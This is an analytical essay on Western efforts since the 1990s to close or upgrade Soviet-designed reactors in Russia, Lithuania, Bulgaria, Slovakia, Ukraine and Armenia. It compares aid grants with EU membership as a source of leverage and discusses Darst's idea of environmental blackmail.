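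In June 1999 the department followed its rule and refused Russia's request for help replacing a main steam isolation valve at a VVER-440/230 plant, because a new valve might extend the plant's operation. Such a valve shuts off the pipe carrying steam to the turbine and limits the damage if a steam pipe breaks, so the department may have given up some immediate safety in the hope that the reactor would close sooner. That made sense only if Russia might close the reactor without a new valve.

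A month earlier, the Russian economy minister had made it clear in a letter to a representative of the German chancellor that Russia had no such intention. The minister thanked the donors and said their aid was helping Russia to modernise all its nuclear plants, including the high-risk reactors, under a programme that ran to 2010. The State Department's coordinator for nuclear safety told GAO that donors had never meant the aid to extend the reactors' lives, but that the countries operating them had never accepted this view. According to the coordinator, the donors had decided that the known dangers justified helping, and realised only later that their help might encourage these countries to keep the plants running.

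Experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the IAEA told GAO that the aid had encouraged longer operation of the reactors. This shows that the effect was widely suspected, but not how large it was. Another IAEA official pointed out that Russia had been saying for years that it would keep its reactors. The minister's letter may therefore just have been thanks for Western help with something Russia would have done anyway.

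Smolensk 1 gives a rough idea of how much safer Western aid had to make a reactor to offset a longer operating life. This RBMK entered service in 1982 with a design life of 30 years, so in 1992 it had 20 years left. Nuclear Engineering International reports that Russia has extended its operation to 2027, 35 years after 1992. Assuming a constant yearly chance of an accident, aid that caused the entire extension would still have lowered the total risk if it cut that chance by more than about 43 per cent, since 20 is 57 per cent of 35. Donors had hoped for closure in the late 1990s. If the reactor would otherwise have shut in 1998, the aid would have had to cut the yearly risk by more than four-fifths. But nobody has shown that Russia would have closed Smolensk 1 that early if the West had sent nothing. Refusing aid was therefore probably the more dangerous choice in Russia, where the donors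 had little influence over closing dates. It could make more sense in a country that badly wanted something else from the West.

### Russia and the conditions

Russia was the largest recipient and resisted conditions most successfully. According to Van Oudenaren, it accepted conditional money from the EBRD in 1993, promising not to restart Kursk 1, an RBMK, without an adequate safety assessment and to stop running its first-generation reactors. It soon broke these commitments. GAO dates the bank's agreements for individual Russian plants to 1995 and found that they set no dates for closing the reactors. The agreements allowed the reactors to run on mostly annual permits while engineers carried out detailed safety analyses.

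By 1998 the bank had concluded that Russian authorities were very reluctant to accept even these terms. The Russian nuclear regulator did not feel bound by them, although it would have to apply them. The bank doubted that the safety analyses would be ready on time.

The size of the grants helps to explain this. They were $23 million for two reactors at Kola, $32 million for four at Leningrad and $24 million for two at Novovoronezh, or about $10 million for each reactor. That would pay for useful repairs, but no government would give up a working power station for it. A bank official told GAO that the grants were too small to decide the matter. Van Oudenaren adds that once the account had paid out a grant, it had no second instalment to withhold if the recipient broke its word. Countries hoping to join the European Union had much more to lose by breaking their promises.

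The donors also had goals in Russia that mattered more to them than closing reactors. In April 1996, two months before Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, faced re-election, the leaders of the G7 and Russia held a nuclear safety summit in Moscow. The leaders promised to give absolute priority to safety but did not repeat the G7's call to phase out particular types of reactor. The French president, Jacques Chirac, dismissed the earlier criticism of Soviet designs, claiming that "nobody says such things because it is absurd". Cochran and Bowling thought the G7 had softened its position out of concern for Yeltsin's chances.

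After the minister's 1999 letter, the State Department's coordinator said the donors would have to reconsider their aid to Russia. One idea was to spend more on the Russian regulator, so that it might one day be strong enough to close the worst reactors itself. At least one senior official there agreed with the donors, telling GAO that RBMKs were inherently unsafe and should be shut down. So even after Russia had openly rejected the programme's main goal, the response under discussion was a different kind of aid.

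### The remaining RBMKs and the end of cooperation

Russia is now the only country that runs RBMKs. It has seven, three at Smolensk, two at Leningrad and two at Kursk, according to the nuclear news agency NucNet. It had eleven in 1999 and has extended the licences of all eleven since 2000, as World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Russia* records. Kola's two VVER-440/230s also received extensions. The first Leningrad units did not close until 2018 and 2020. World Nuclear Association's *Russia* lists extended lives of about 45 years for the remaining RBMKs and projects that the last will close by the mid-2030s. Russia is building replacements, and the first at Kursk entered commercial operation in May 2026. Russia is closing the old reactors on its own timetable, some three decades later than the 1993 study found possible.

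Russian operators say that the RBMKs are far safer than they were. *Safety of RBMK units at Kursk NPP increased 100 times* (2026), an article on the Russian news site www1.ru, describes modern RBMKs as self-protected, with passive safety systems that keep working if any single part fails. American specialists warned against this sort of figure in 1999 because it means little without the calculation behind it. The hundredfold claim has also become harder to check from abroad.

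Norway's work in Russia shows how the access ended. Norway borders Russia near the Kola plant, and since the early 1990s it has set aside nearly 2.5 billion kroner for nuclear safety and security in Russia, Ukraine and other countries, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *International cooperation on nuclear safety and security in a changed Europe*. Norwegian money helped to improve safety at Kola and to cut the Cold War stock of spent fuel and radioactive waste in north-west Russia by more than half. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Norway scaled this work back but did not stop it. *Russian-Norwegian cooperation up and running* (2015), in the newsletter of the Russian state nuclear company Rosatom, reported that Norwegian regulators visited the Kola plant in 2015.

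Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the projects. At a meeting of the two countries' nuclear safety commission that year, Norway announced that it had frozen all payments. According to High North News' *Meeting of the Norwegian-Russian Nuclear Commission*, the head of the Russian delegation replied, "We will continue without Norway." RUSI's *Norway Helped Manage a Soviet Nuclear Legacy for 25 Years* reports that the commission then stopped functioning and that the clean-up of the spent nuclear fuel store at Andreeva Bay, which Britain had also helped to pay for, was left unfinished. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' plan for 2025 to 2030 keeps funding for projects with the Russian authorities frozen and makes Ukraine its main concern.

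The Kola reactors near Norway's border were still dangerous when Norway stopped its aid because of the war. The ministry expects to know less about nuclear safety in the Arctic as a result, and plans more environmental monitoring to compensate. It also wants to keep the two countries' agreement on early notification of accidents, but is unsure that Russia will honour it. Even before the war, Russia had never told Norway about an accident involving a military reactor, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Pauses Nuclear Safety Cooperation With Norway in the North* (2022). Russia gave no warning in 2019 when fire broke out on the nuclear-powered submarine Losharik off the Kola Peninsula, or later that year when a nuclear-powered weapon exploded in the White Sea and killed five experts from Rosatom.

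## Reactor closure as a condition of joining the European Union

Bulgaria, Lithuania and Slovakia accepted Western repair money in the 1990s and then evaded or broke their promises about closing reactors, much as Russia did. Unlike Russia, they wanted to join the European Union. The three countries closed all eight of their high-risk reactors by the end of 2009. Van Oudenaren, who followed them up to early 2001, thought the prospect of membership had persuaded their governments to act where grants had failed. Lithuania is the hardest test of this idea, because in 1993 it relied on nuclear power more heavily than any other country.

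### Lithuania's dependence on Ignalina

That year the Ignalina plant produced 88.1 per cent of Lithuania's electricity. Its two RBMKs, which started up in 1983 and 1987, were designed to produce 50 per cent more power than those at Chernobyl. In the late 1980s environmentalists and the independence movement campaigned against the plant as a symbol of Soviet domination and a danger to Lithuanians. Their view changed with independence, because without Ignalina Lithuania would have had to buy more oil and gas from Russia. Moscow had already cut off supplies once while trying to suppress the nationalists.

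Western governments wanted every RBMK shut as soon as possible, but at Ignalina they paid for repairs and asked Lithuania for a promise of eventual closure, without ever seriously pressing it to close the plant at once. Sweden, which had received fallout from Chernobyl, set up a project called Barselina to pass on safety assessment methods and improvements from its own Barsebäck plant.

In February 1994 Lithuania accepted ECU 33 million, then about $41.6 million, from the Nuclear Safety Account, the repair fund run by the EBRD. The money paid for fire protection, a training simulator and environmental monitoring equipment. In return, Lithuania agreed to complete a thorough safety assessment of both reactors by mid-1996. It could run Unit 1 after June 1998 only under a new licence, based on a check by independent experts and a study of future electricity demand and the cost of upgrades. It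 also agreed to stop each reactor when its pressure tubes, the channels that hold the fuel, needed replacing. Engineers expected this between 1998 and 2004.

The agreement therefore contained no fixed closing date. Lithuania could argue about when the tubes had worn out, or fit new ones. In an energy plan published the same year, the government concluded that both reactors could run safely until some time between 2005 and 2010 if electricity exports paid for further upgrades. The plan did not strictly contradict the agreement with the bank, but keeping Ignalina running that long was not why the donors had paid for repairs.

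In 1996 Ignalina's staff carried out the first safety assessment of an RBMK to the standard that Western regulators expect, with help from American and European regulators and the reactor's Russian designer. The EBRD appointed a panel of international experts to review the assessment and the people responsible for it. In February 1997 the panel reported that neither the plant's managers nor the Lithuanian regulator had cooperated adequately, and neither fully understood or accepted its responsibility for fixing the safety problems. It warned that failure to correct this would justify immediate shutdown. The panel estimated that the necessary modifications would cost $120 million, nearly three times the 1994 grant, and advised against restarting either reactor after maintenance in late 1997 unless the plant had resolved certain key safety issues.

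Lithuania announced a second improvement programme, which it said covered all the assessment's recommendations. In a new energy strategy, the government also concluded that Ignalina would be the cheapest source of electricity for as long as the plant lasted. It was willing to make the repairs, but it used them as a reason to keep the reactors running.

The account's donors responded by moving the licensing deadline from June 1998 to May 1999. In March 1998 the EU's environment commissioner, Ritt Bjerregaard, visited the plant and said Lithuania had to close it to join. Lithuanian officials said closure was financially impossible and called the demand "tantamount to blackmail". The government also refused to promise not to replace Unit 1's fuel channels.

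Foreign pressure had more effect on the regulator. It licensed the reactors for only a year at a time, after each annual maintenance stop, so it and the Western agencies advising it could regularly demand repairs. In May 1999 it kept Unit 1 off the grid until the plant had finished certain safety upgrades, despite protests by dozens of workers in Vilnius, and it allowed a restart in late July. This was a clear improvement on the conduct the panel had criticised two years earlier, but the government had still not agreed to close any reactor.

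### Kozloduy and the 1995 restart

In June 1993 Bulgaria promised to close Units 1 and 2 of its Kozloduy plant by the end of 1997 and Units 3 and 4 by the end of 1998, in return for ECU 24 million from the Nuclear Safety Account. The plant produced 45.5 per cent of the country's electricity in 1994. Bulgaria was the first country to accept firm closing dates in exchange for Western help.

The state company that ran the plant made the grant part of a larger repair programme and put in ECU 57.8 million of its own, more than twice what the account had given. It was then reluctant to write off the investment after four years. The Socialists returned to power after the December 1994 elections, and by mid-1995 officials were claiming that the two older reactors could run until 2004 and the other two until at least 2010.

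The dispute peaked that autumn, when Bulgaria prepared to restart Unit 1 after routine maintenance. Western experts feared that the reactor's steel pressure vessel had become so brittle that sudden cooling might cause an accident. The G7 ambassadors in Sofia formally asked the government not to restart the reactor without extensive further tests. Bulgarian officials replied that their own institutes and the reactor's Russian designer had already tested the vessel thoroughly. One Bulgarian commentator called the signing of the 1993 agreement "an act of national nihilism". The European Parliament voted unanimously for an immediate shutdown, but Bulgaria restarted the reactor on 4 October.

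The two sides then agreed to test the steel. Bulgaria promised to stop the reactor in May 1996 and let contractors cut samples from the vessel, and it did both. The European Commission agreed to pay about ECU 10.9 million for the tests and for fuel to generate replacement electricity. The results, from a Moscow institute, were better than many experts had predicted and indicated that the vessel could withstand a sudden cooling. The French and German safety institutes accepted this but found other faults, and wanted major upgrades if the unit was to run beyond 1998. The exposed states had overestimated one danger, and they learned this only because Bulgaria let them test the steel.

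In March 1998 Bulgaria confirmed that it would not keep to the agreed dates for closing reactors, and a month later the EBRD accepted a postponement.

### Bohunice, Mochovce and Austria's veto

Slovakia wanted to keep its old reactors and finish new ones. The Bohunice plant, which supplied about half the country's electricity, had two VVER-440/230s and two of the newer VVER-440/213s. Four more of the newer type stood unfinished at Mochovce. In March 1995 the EBRD was ready to lend DM 412.5 million for a consortium led by Electricité de France, the French state power company, to complete two of the Mochovce reactors. Its conditions included closing the two older Bohunice reactors by 2000 and raising electricity prices. Slovakia objected to both and withdrew its request at the last minute.

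Slovakia could refuse because it had a cheaper offer. A Czech and Russian consortium proposed to finish the work at Mochovce for about a third less, with $150 million of Russian finance. For the West this was worse than no project, since Mochovce would open with lower safety standards while the old Bohunice reactors kept running. In April 1996 Slovakia eased these concerns by giving the safety-related work to a French and German consortium. Van Oudenaren suspects that Slovakia also hoped to win allies in the EU's two largest member states.

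Austria, which borders Slovakia and has no nuclear power stations, was the most persistent opponent. It had joined the EU in 1995 and, like every member, could veto the entry of new ones. Austria threatened to block Slovakia's entry if it completed Mochovce on terms other than those of the EBRD and the European Commission, and threatened a veto again in May 1998, shortly before the plant was due to start. Neither threat worked. Relations between the West and Vladimír Mečiar's government had deteriorated so far that Slovakia had little prospect of early membership, and therefore little to lose from a veto.

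### The promises of 1999

The EU made closure a condition of membership gradually. The European Commission raised nuclear safety in its 1997 opinions on the three countries' applications, and in March 1998 it asked Bulgaria and Slovakia to draw up realistic plans for closing their oldest reactors. But none of the three was among the six countries chosen for the first round of accession talks, and the request had little immediate effect. In spring 1999 Bulgaria's prime minister, Ivan Kostov, was still calling the demand for a firm timetable a "meaningless diktat".

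That changed when it became clear that EU governments meant to open talks with the remaining applicants in early 2000. In September, shortly before the Commission was due to publish its assessments of the applicants, Lithuania promised to close Unit 1 by 2005. According to Van Oudenaren, the member states would not have agreed to invite Lithuania to talks without that promise. In the same month, Slovakia announced that it would close the two old Bohunice reactors in 2006 and 2008. The Commission recommended talks with Bulgaria on condition that it settled a timetable for closing reactors at Kozloduy, and in late November Bulgaria agreed to shut Units 1 and 2 by 2003 and Units 3 and 4 by 2006. The EU offered it €200 million in grants for decommissioning and a loan of €212.5 million to modernise its newer reactors.

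After six years of evasion, all three governments gave way within about three months of one another, which is strong evidence that the invitation mattered. Slovakia also had other reasons. Mečiar had lost power in September 1998, and new forecasts suggested that the country would need less electricity. These reasons apply less well to Lithuania and Bulgaria, which were still planning to upgrade their old reactors and extend their lives.

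The EU also compromised. Its governments did not want nuclear safety alone to keep Bulgaria out of the talks, so they accepted closure dates years later than those in the 1993 agreement. Austria wanted the old Bohunice reactors shut in 2000 and again threatened to block Slovakia, but in December 1999 it let the talks go ahead. A year earlier, Sweden had reportedly argued that Lithuania should be allowed to begin talks before shutting Ignalina, even though Sweden was much closer to the plant than most member states and had an anti-nuclear policy at home.

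Lithuania had promised to close only one reactor and wanted to wait until 2004 to set a date for the other. The Commission insisted that the second close by 2009 at the latest. In late 2000 a new prime minister, Rolandas Paksas, publicly opposed closing Ignalina at all, arguing that electricity was the country's largest earner of foreign currency, but his government soon backed down. Lithuania's accession treaty required Unit 1 to close by the end of 2004 and Unit 2 by the end of 2009, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the nuclear decommissioning assistance programme* (2025).

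### Why membership worked better than grants

Van Oudenaren attributes the difference partly to when the reward was given. Donors had wanted to pay out the Nuclear Safety Account's grants as quickly as possible, and once they had, the account had nothing left to withhold, as with Russia. The EU could withhold membership until an applicant had made its commitments, and could refuse to continue at each stage of the talks.

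Paying the grants in instalments might not have helped much. Refusing to pay for the next set of fire doors at Kozloduy would have punished Bulgaria by leaving a fire there more dangerous, which was what donors feared. The EU, however, could refuse membership without making the reactors less safe. Membership was also worth far more than ECU 24 million, so the size of the reward may have mattered as much as its timing. It is impossible to separate the two effects in these three cases, because the larger reward was also the later one.

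Van Oudenaren also points to resistance inside the applicant countries. Plant managers found it hard to accept that they were supposed to help foreigners close their most valuable assets, and regulators were too weak to overrule them. The Russian nuclear industry could offer opponents of closure in Bulgaria and Slovakia cheap loans and fuel, though it mattered much less in Lithuania. The prospect of membership made these obstacles easier to overcome because it gave ministers in other parts of the government, and voters with no interest in reactors, a reason to want the dispute settled.

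### What happened after accession

Van Oudenaren worried that the EU would lose its leverage over Slovakia, Lithuania and Bulgaria once they joined. He recalled Margaret Thatcher's advice to Spain's prime minister to join first and renegotiate afterwards. He expected Slovakia to join with one or two high-risk reactors still running, but thought Lithuania and Bulgaria would probably not join until after 2010, by which time their old reactors should have closed.

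Lithuania and Slovakia joined the European Union in May 2004, when all four of their high-risk reactors were still operating. Bulgaria joined in January 2007, after closing its last two high-risk reactors in 2006. All eight high-risk reactors in the three countries closed by the agreed dates, according to the European Court of Auditors' *EU Financial Assistance for the Decommissioning of Nuclear Plants* (2011).

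| Reactor | Closing date in the EBRD's terms | Date promised to the EU | Year closed | End of design life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy 1 | End of 1997 | 2003 | 2002 | 2004 |
| Kozloduy 2 | End of 1997 | 2003 | 2002 | 2005 |
| Kozloduy 3 and 4 | End of 1998 | 2006 | 2006 | 2011 |
| Bohunice 1 | 2000 (Slovakia refused) | 2006 | 2006 | 2008 |
| Bohunice 2 | 2000 (Slovakia refused) | 2008 | 2008 | 2010 |
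| Ignalina 1 | When its tubes wore out, about 1998–2004 | End of 2004 | 2004 | 2013 |
| Ignalina 2 | When its tubes wore out, about 1998–2004 | End of 2009 | 2009 | 2017 |

The three countries gave up a total of 36 reactor-years of design life, 17 of them at Ignalina. The actual loss was probably larger, since their governments had hoped to run some of the reactors beyond their design lives, as Russia did with the same types. But Ignalina 1 closed within the period foreseen in the 1994 agreement, so for that reactor membership replaced a vague expectation of closure with a firm date.

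Half of the reactors therefore closed after their countries had joined the European Union. The threat of withholding membership explains why the governments promised to close them, but not why Lithuania shut Ignalina 2 more than five years after joining. Closing the plant was unpopular. In a Lithuanian referendum in October 2008, 91.4 per cent of valid votes favoured running it for as long as it was technically safe, but no longer than it took to build a replacement. The referendum was invalid because turnout was 48.4 per cent, about 42,000 voters short of the required 50 per cent.

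By then the closing dates were part of a treaty, and breaking them would have put Lithuania in conflict with EU law. President Valdas Adamkus opposed the extension, saying it would breach the country's international commitments. The EU was also still paying for decommissioning. Protocol No 4 to the treaty committed it to continue its support after 2006, because the work was an exceptional burden for so small an economy. Based on figures in the European Court of Auditors' *EU nuclear decommissioning assistance programmes in Lithuania, Bulgaria and Slovakia* (2016), about 71 per cent of the €1.8 billion that the EU allocated to Ignalina between 1999 and 2020 belonged to budgets that began in 2007 or later. Lithuania would have put much of that money at risk by running Unit 2 past 2009. This arrangement supplied the later instalments that the Nuclear Safety Account had lacked. Events after 2001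 therefore support Van Oudenaren's account of why the grants failed, although the loss of leverage he feared did not prevent closure.

Lithuania kept some leverage. The European Court of Auditors found that, until June 2014, Lithuanian law prohibited irreversibly ending operations at Unit 1 before there was enough money for the decommissioning work. By then the reactor had been shut for almost ten years and would have been extremely difficult to restart, so the law probably served more to remind donors that money was needed than to prepare for a restart.

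### The cost of closing

Until it closed, Ignalina met about 70 per cent of Lithuania's electricity demand. The government expected household electricity prices to rise by 30 per cent in 2010, and analysts thought the closure might take 1 to 1.5 per cent off economic growth. Lithuania was already in a deep recession, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the closure caused. The country also became more dependent on Russian energy, as it had feared in the early 1990s. Power lines to Sweden and Poland opened only in 2015, and Lithuania kept importing Russian gas until 2022.

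A new nuclear plant at the same site might have replaced some of the lost output. The government planned one with Latvia, Estonia and the Japanese company Hitachi, but nearly 65 per cent of voters rejected it in an advisory referendum in October 2012, nineteen months after the Fukushima accident in Japan. Another possible reason for the result is that many people who had wanted to keep Ignalina in 2008 valued its cheap power but did not want to pay for a new plant.

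The EU's support for all three countries totalled €3.8 billion by 2020. Until 2013 this covered replacement energy as well as decommissioning. Bulgaria received about €1.1 billion and Slovakia about €850 million, according to the European Court of Auditors. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) puts the full decommissioning budget for Ignalina at €3.3 billion, of which Lithuania has committed to pay 14 per cent, or about €470 million. That budget excludes burying the spent fuel deep underground, which Lithuania must also fund. In 2016 the auditors estimated that final disposal would double the total cost of decommissioning at the three sites.

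Taking the reactors apart has proved much slower than closing them. In 2011, work at Ignalina was forecast to end in 2029. By 2016 the date was 2038, and the European Commission now expects 2049. Part of the reason is that nobody has dismantled graphite cores on this scale before. The European Court of Auditors also thought that the EU's funding had not rewarded timely and economical work. The EU may pay up to 86 per cent of the cost at Ignalina, so Lithuania pays little of the cost of a delay. Bulgaria and Slovakia have had to provide at least half of their programmes' funding since 2021, and their work is much further advanced, although their type of reactor is also easier to dismantle.

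The European Commission has proposed another €678 million for Ignalina for 2028 to 2034, and wants the plant to cut its decommissioning workforce by at least a third. In June 2026 the member governments agreed on most of the text (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing the nuclear decommissioning assistance programme*, 2026) but left the 86 per cent limit to be settled later.

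## Chernobyl's last reactors, Metsamor and Astravets

Ukraine, Armenia and Belarus have also run reactors that worried other countries, but the European Union was not offering them membership. Ukraine closed the Chernobyl plant after years of argument about money. Armenia turned down a European offer and still runs its old reactor at Metsamor. Belarus built two new reactors at Astravets, about 40 kilometres from Lithuania's capital, and is preparing to build a third.

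### What the G7 promised Ukraine

After the 1986 explosion, Soviet engineers restarted Chernobyl's three other reactors. Unit 2 stopped after a fire in 1991 and Unit 1 closed in 1996, leaving only Unit 3, an RBMK in the same building as the ruins of Unit 4. In 1994 the G7 offered Ukraine $200 million to close the plant. According to *Cash for a Nuclear Mess*, a Moscow Times opinion article from that year, the offer suggested that the West might remain hostage to Soviet nuclear incompetence for decades.

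President Leonid Kuchma said in April 1995 that Ukraine would close Chernobyl by 2000. On 20 December, in Ottawa, Ukraine signed a memorandum of understanding with the G7 governments and the European Commission to support that decision. Donors had already committed $498 million in grants: $349 million for nuclear safety and decommissioning, $102 million for energy investment, $43 million for reforming the electricity industry and $4 million for planning help for the plant's workers. Another $1,809 million, all for energy investment, would come as loans, some of which still depended on feasibility studies.

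The two sides agreed that projects that earned money should generally rely on loans and Ukraine's own funds, while grants would go to work that earned nothing, such as decommissioning. Ukraine most wanted to finish two half-built reactors, Khmelnytskyi 2 and Rivne 4, which would sell electricity and so needed loans. The G7 promised only to work with international lenders to prepare these projects "based upon least-cost planning principles", so a bank could still decide that Ukraine had cheaper ways to get its power. Ukraine came to see the reactors as part of what it was owed for closing Chernobyl, and much of the later quarrel came from this difference in understanding.

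The memorandum also restated that responsibility for nuclear safety "lies exclusively with the operating state". Legally, then, the donors were helping Ukraine with its own duty. But they acknowledged that early closure would harm Ukraine's economy, which gave Ukraine an argument for compensation.

Western governments also put pressure on Ukraine. Before the signing, Ukraine's environment minister, Yuri Kostenko, complained that they had made clear they would stop the credits the country needed for its energy industry if it refused to sign, according to Jamestown Foundation's *G-7 Pressure Ends in Deal to Close Chernobyl* (1995). Ukrainian negotiators also asked why the West was so insistent about Chernobyl when Russia ran reactors of the same type at Kursk, 60 kilometres from Ukraine's border. The G7 wanted those reactors shut too, but its agreements with Russia set no closing dates.

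### "Nuclear blackmail"

In May 1998 the leaders of the G8, the G7 plus Russia, repeated the demand that Ukraine close Chernobyl by 2000. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine* (1998), they did not mention the money they had pledged, almost none of which had arrived. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Kostenko, who was leaving office, said Ukraine had received $230 million of the $2 billion it needed.

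Kuchma warned that month that without help to finish the two reactors and make the destroyed one safe, Ukraine would act alone or turn to Russia. Ten days later the head of Energoatom, the state nuclear company, said that Chernobyl's Unit 2 could run for another five to seven years with modest spending. In July the government announced that it would delay closing the plant unless the G7 found money for the new reactors, which it then estimated would cost $1.2 billion. Western diplomats called this "nuclear blackmail", according to the Financial Post's *Ukraine 'Blackmailing' West for Nuclear Reactors* (1998). Russia's atomic energy minister had used the same phrase about Ukraine's demands, while maintaining that Chernobyl was roughly as safe as similar plants elsewhere in the former Soviet Union, most of which he oversaw.

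Officials in Kyiv were divided over carrying out the threat. The energy ministry proposed running Units 2 and 3 until 2016. The environment and nuclear safety ministry told the cabinet there were no grounds for restarting Unit 2 or for keeping Unit 3 open after 2000, since nobody had fully inspected Unit 2 or worked out what a restart would cost.

The G7 had asked the EBRD to lend for the new reactors, but the bank was reluctant. According to Zaborsky's *US-Ukrainian Nuclear Cooperation* (1999), the bank said Ukraine already had a large energy surplus that it was using inefficiently. Customers were also failing to pay. In 1998 Ukraine's nuclear plants received cash for only 5.5 per cent of the electricity they produced, and by February 1999 they owed their staff about $42 million in wages. Workers at all five plants set up tent camps and stayed there between shifts without sleep or food.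 Two more reactors would not solve these problems, and a company that could not collect its bills was a poor candidate for a large loan. Under pressure from the G7, the bank nevertheless agreed in principle to back the project.

In March 2000 the Ukrainian cabinet decided to close Chernobyl that year. Kuchma announced the exact date in June, during a visit by US President Bill Clinton, according to the plant history on Chornobyl NPP's website. On 7 December the EBRD approved a loan of $215 million. Six days later the European Commission approved a loan of $585 million from Euratom, the EU's atomic energy community, according to Agence Europe's *Commission approves a 585 million dollar loan* (2000). Staff shut down Unit 3 on Kuchma's order at 13:17 on 15 December, according to Chernobyl NPP's *The last ChNPP Unit was shut down 17 years ago*.

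### What Ukraine received

The two loans were part of a planned $1.48 billion package. Nuclear Engineering International listed the other expected contributors as export credit agencies ($348.3 million), Energoatom ($158.6 million), Russia ($123.7 million) and the Ukrainian government ($50 million). Greenpeace's *EBRD Ignores Safety Concerns With Approval Of Chernobyl Replacement Reactors* (2000) reported that the EBRD attached 35 conditions to its loan and that nine of the bank's member countries were believed to have voted against it. One condition was confirmation that Chernobyl had closed permanently, so Ukraine had to act before it was paid, unlike the countries that had taken Nuclear Safety Account grants.

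Ukraine never received most of the package because its government rejected the bank's terms in late 2001. It finished the two reactors largely with its own money and Russian help, and started them in 2004. The EBRD and Euratom then lent about $125 million for safety improvements, less than a sixth of what they had approved in 2000. Foreign governments spent far more on the ruined Unit 4. They paid for most of the roughly €1.5 billion steel arch that engineers slid over the wreckage in 2016. The donors had always been more willing to pay to make the ruins safe, which protected their own citizens, than to fund reactors that would earn money for Ukraine.

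### Danger as something to sell

In *Smokestack Diplomacy* (2001), the political scientist Robert Darst treated Chernobyl as part of a wider pattern. Drawing on more than 150 interviews, he compared nuclear safety, air pollution and Baltic Sea pollution from the late 1960s to the 1990s. He noted that the Soviet Union had been keener on environmental cooperation with the West in the second half of the 1980s, before the Cold War ended, than its successor states were afterwards. He argued that Moscow had used cooperation to look like a good partner. The new governments were short of money and generally agreed to deal with cross-border pollution only when somebody paid them.

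Darst borrowed part of his reasoning from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that the victims of pollution may benefit from paying the polluter to stop. Suppose a reactor is worth V a year to the operating state, and the risk of an accident costs its neighbours D a year. If D is greater than V, both sides gain if the neighbours pay the operating state any yearly amount between V and D to close the reactor. For example, if V is $50 million and D is $200 million, a payment of $100 million leaves the operating state $50 million better off and its neighbours $100 million better off.

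But the possibility of payment also gives the operating state an incentive to let its reactor look dangerous, because neighbours who fear it more will pay more. The state also gains by exaggerating how much it needs the electricity, since outsiders find V hard to measure. The EBRD's dispute with Ukraine over surplus power was in effect about V.

Darst described three harmful results. Governments may take more risks because they expect others to bear part of the cost, which economists call moral hazard. Money may go into modernising a polluting plant that would otherwise have had to close, much as repairs may have prolonged the lives of some Soviet-designed reactors. And a government may threaten to make a danger worse, or to let it continue, unless foreigners pay. Darst called this environmental blackmail and found two cases. Ukraine threatened to keep Chernobyl running, and Russia threatened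 to keep dumping radioactive waste at sea until richer countries helped process it.

He considered such blackmail rare because many conditions have to hold at once. One is that donors cannot easily take their money elsewhere. In the Baltic Sea, his most successful case, they could, because the pollution came from many towns and donors could turn to another if one asked too much for cleaning up its sewage. They had no such alternative with Chernobyl, a single site known across Europe after 1986.

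Ukraine had a fair reply to the charge of blackmail. A blackmailer usually threatens to do something that would be pointless if the victim could not pay, but Ukraine had an ordinary reason to go on generating electricity and wanted compensation for stopping. It could also say that it was holding the G7 to its word, because the memorandum listed the two reactors as priority projects and little money had come.

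The strength of that reply depends on whether Ukraine needed the power. Carlos Pascual, the American ambassador in Kyiv from 2000 to 2003, argued in *Chernobyl's Lesson* (2006) that it did not. He wrote that Ukraine had excess capacity all along but could not pay for fuel or replace old plants, because it lacked market prices and a way of collecting revenue. In his account, reforms to the electricity industry made closure possible, and the threat of blackouts had been exaggerated. This weakens Ukraine's claim that it needed two new reactors as replacements. But if V was as low as Pascual implied, Ukraine might have closed Chernobyl for much less than it asked, and the donors' promises may have mattered less than either side supposed. The timing only partly fits Pascual's explanation. Ukraine agreed in 1995 to close the plant by 2000, but the reforms began only in 2000, so they may explain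 how the government kept its promise but not why it made it.

People at the time also disagreed about who had won. CEE Bankwatch, a campaign group that opposed the new reactors, accused the EBRD of giving in to Ukraine's "blackmailing efforts", in Nuclear Monitor's *EBRD approves K2R4 loan* (2000). PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, commended Ukraine for closing the plant and the international community for its major financial help. Since the large loans later fell through, one could just as easily argue that Ukraine got too little for the closure. It shut Chernobyl after the loans were approved but before they were paid out, so it had nothing left to withhold when it found the lenders' terms unacceptable.

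There is less support here for moral hazard. Unpaid bills are enough to explain the poor state of Ukraine's plants, without supposing that anyone neglected them to raise the price. Darst did not think exposed states should stop paying. He advised them to coordinate with one another, make recipients compete for money where possible, favour projects that recipients wanted for their own environment, and avoid paying for improvements that would happen anyway.

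### Metsamor

Armenia's plant stands near the town of Metsamor, about 30 kilometres from the capital, Yerevan, and close to the Turkish border. Its two reactors were a version of the VVER-440/230 that Soviet designers had strengthened against earthquakes. An earthquake in northern Armenia in December 1988 killed about 25,000 people. It did not damage the plant, but the Soviet government closed both reactors because it feared another earthquake.

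After independence, Armenia fought Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Azerbaijan and Turkey closed their borders with Armenia. Gas supplies through Georgia were unreliable, and in the winters of the early 1990s many households had electricity for only an hour or two a day. In 1995 Armenia restarted the newer reactor, Unit 2, with Russian help. Western governments thought it unsafe, but Armenians had just lived through several years without it. In terms of Darst's bargain, V was very high, and the Armenian government did not need to exaggerate it.

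The European Union offered €100 million towards closing the reactor. In 1999 Armenia agreed to aim for closure by 2004, but only if it had replacement energy. Its officials said that replacing the plant would cost several times the sum on offer, and they let the date pass. The offer was about twice as much per megawatt as the €200 million in grants that Bulgaria accepted for closing its four high-risk reactors at Kozloduy. But Bulgaria also expected to join the European Union, had newer reactors on the same site, and could trade electricity with most of its neighbours. Armenia had none of these advantages, so the EU's offer had much less effect there.

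The EU then pursued closure without a firm date. Its 2017 agreement with Armenia has a clause on closing the plant safely, which takes account of Armenia's need for replacement capacity. Meanwhile, Russia lent money to extend the reactor's life to 2026. A further extension to 2036 is under way, and in July 2026 the Armenian government approved a progress report on it. *Armenia approves nuclear unit life-extension report*, from the news agency PanARMENIAN.Net, reports 103 measures in the programme and 18 contracts with Rosatom's service company.

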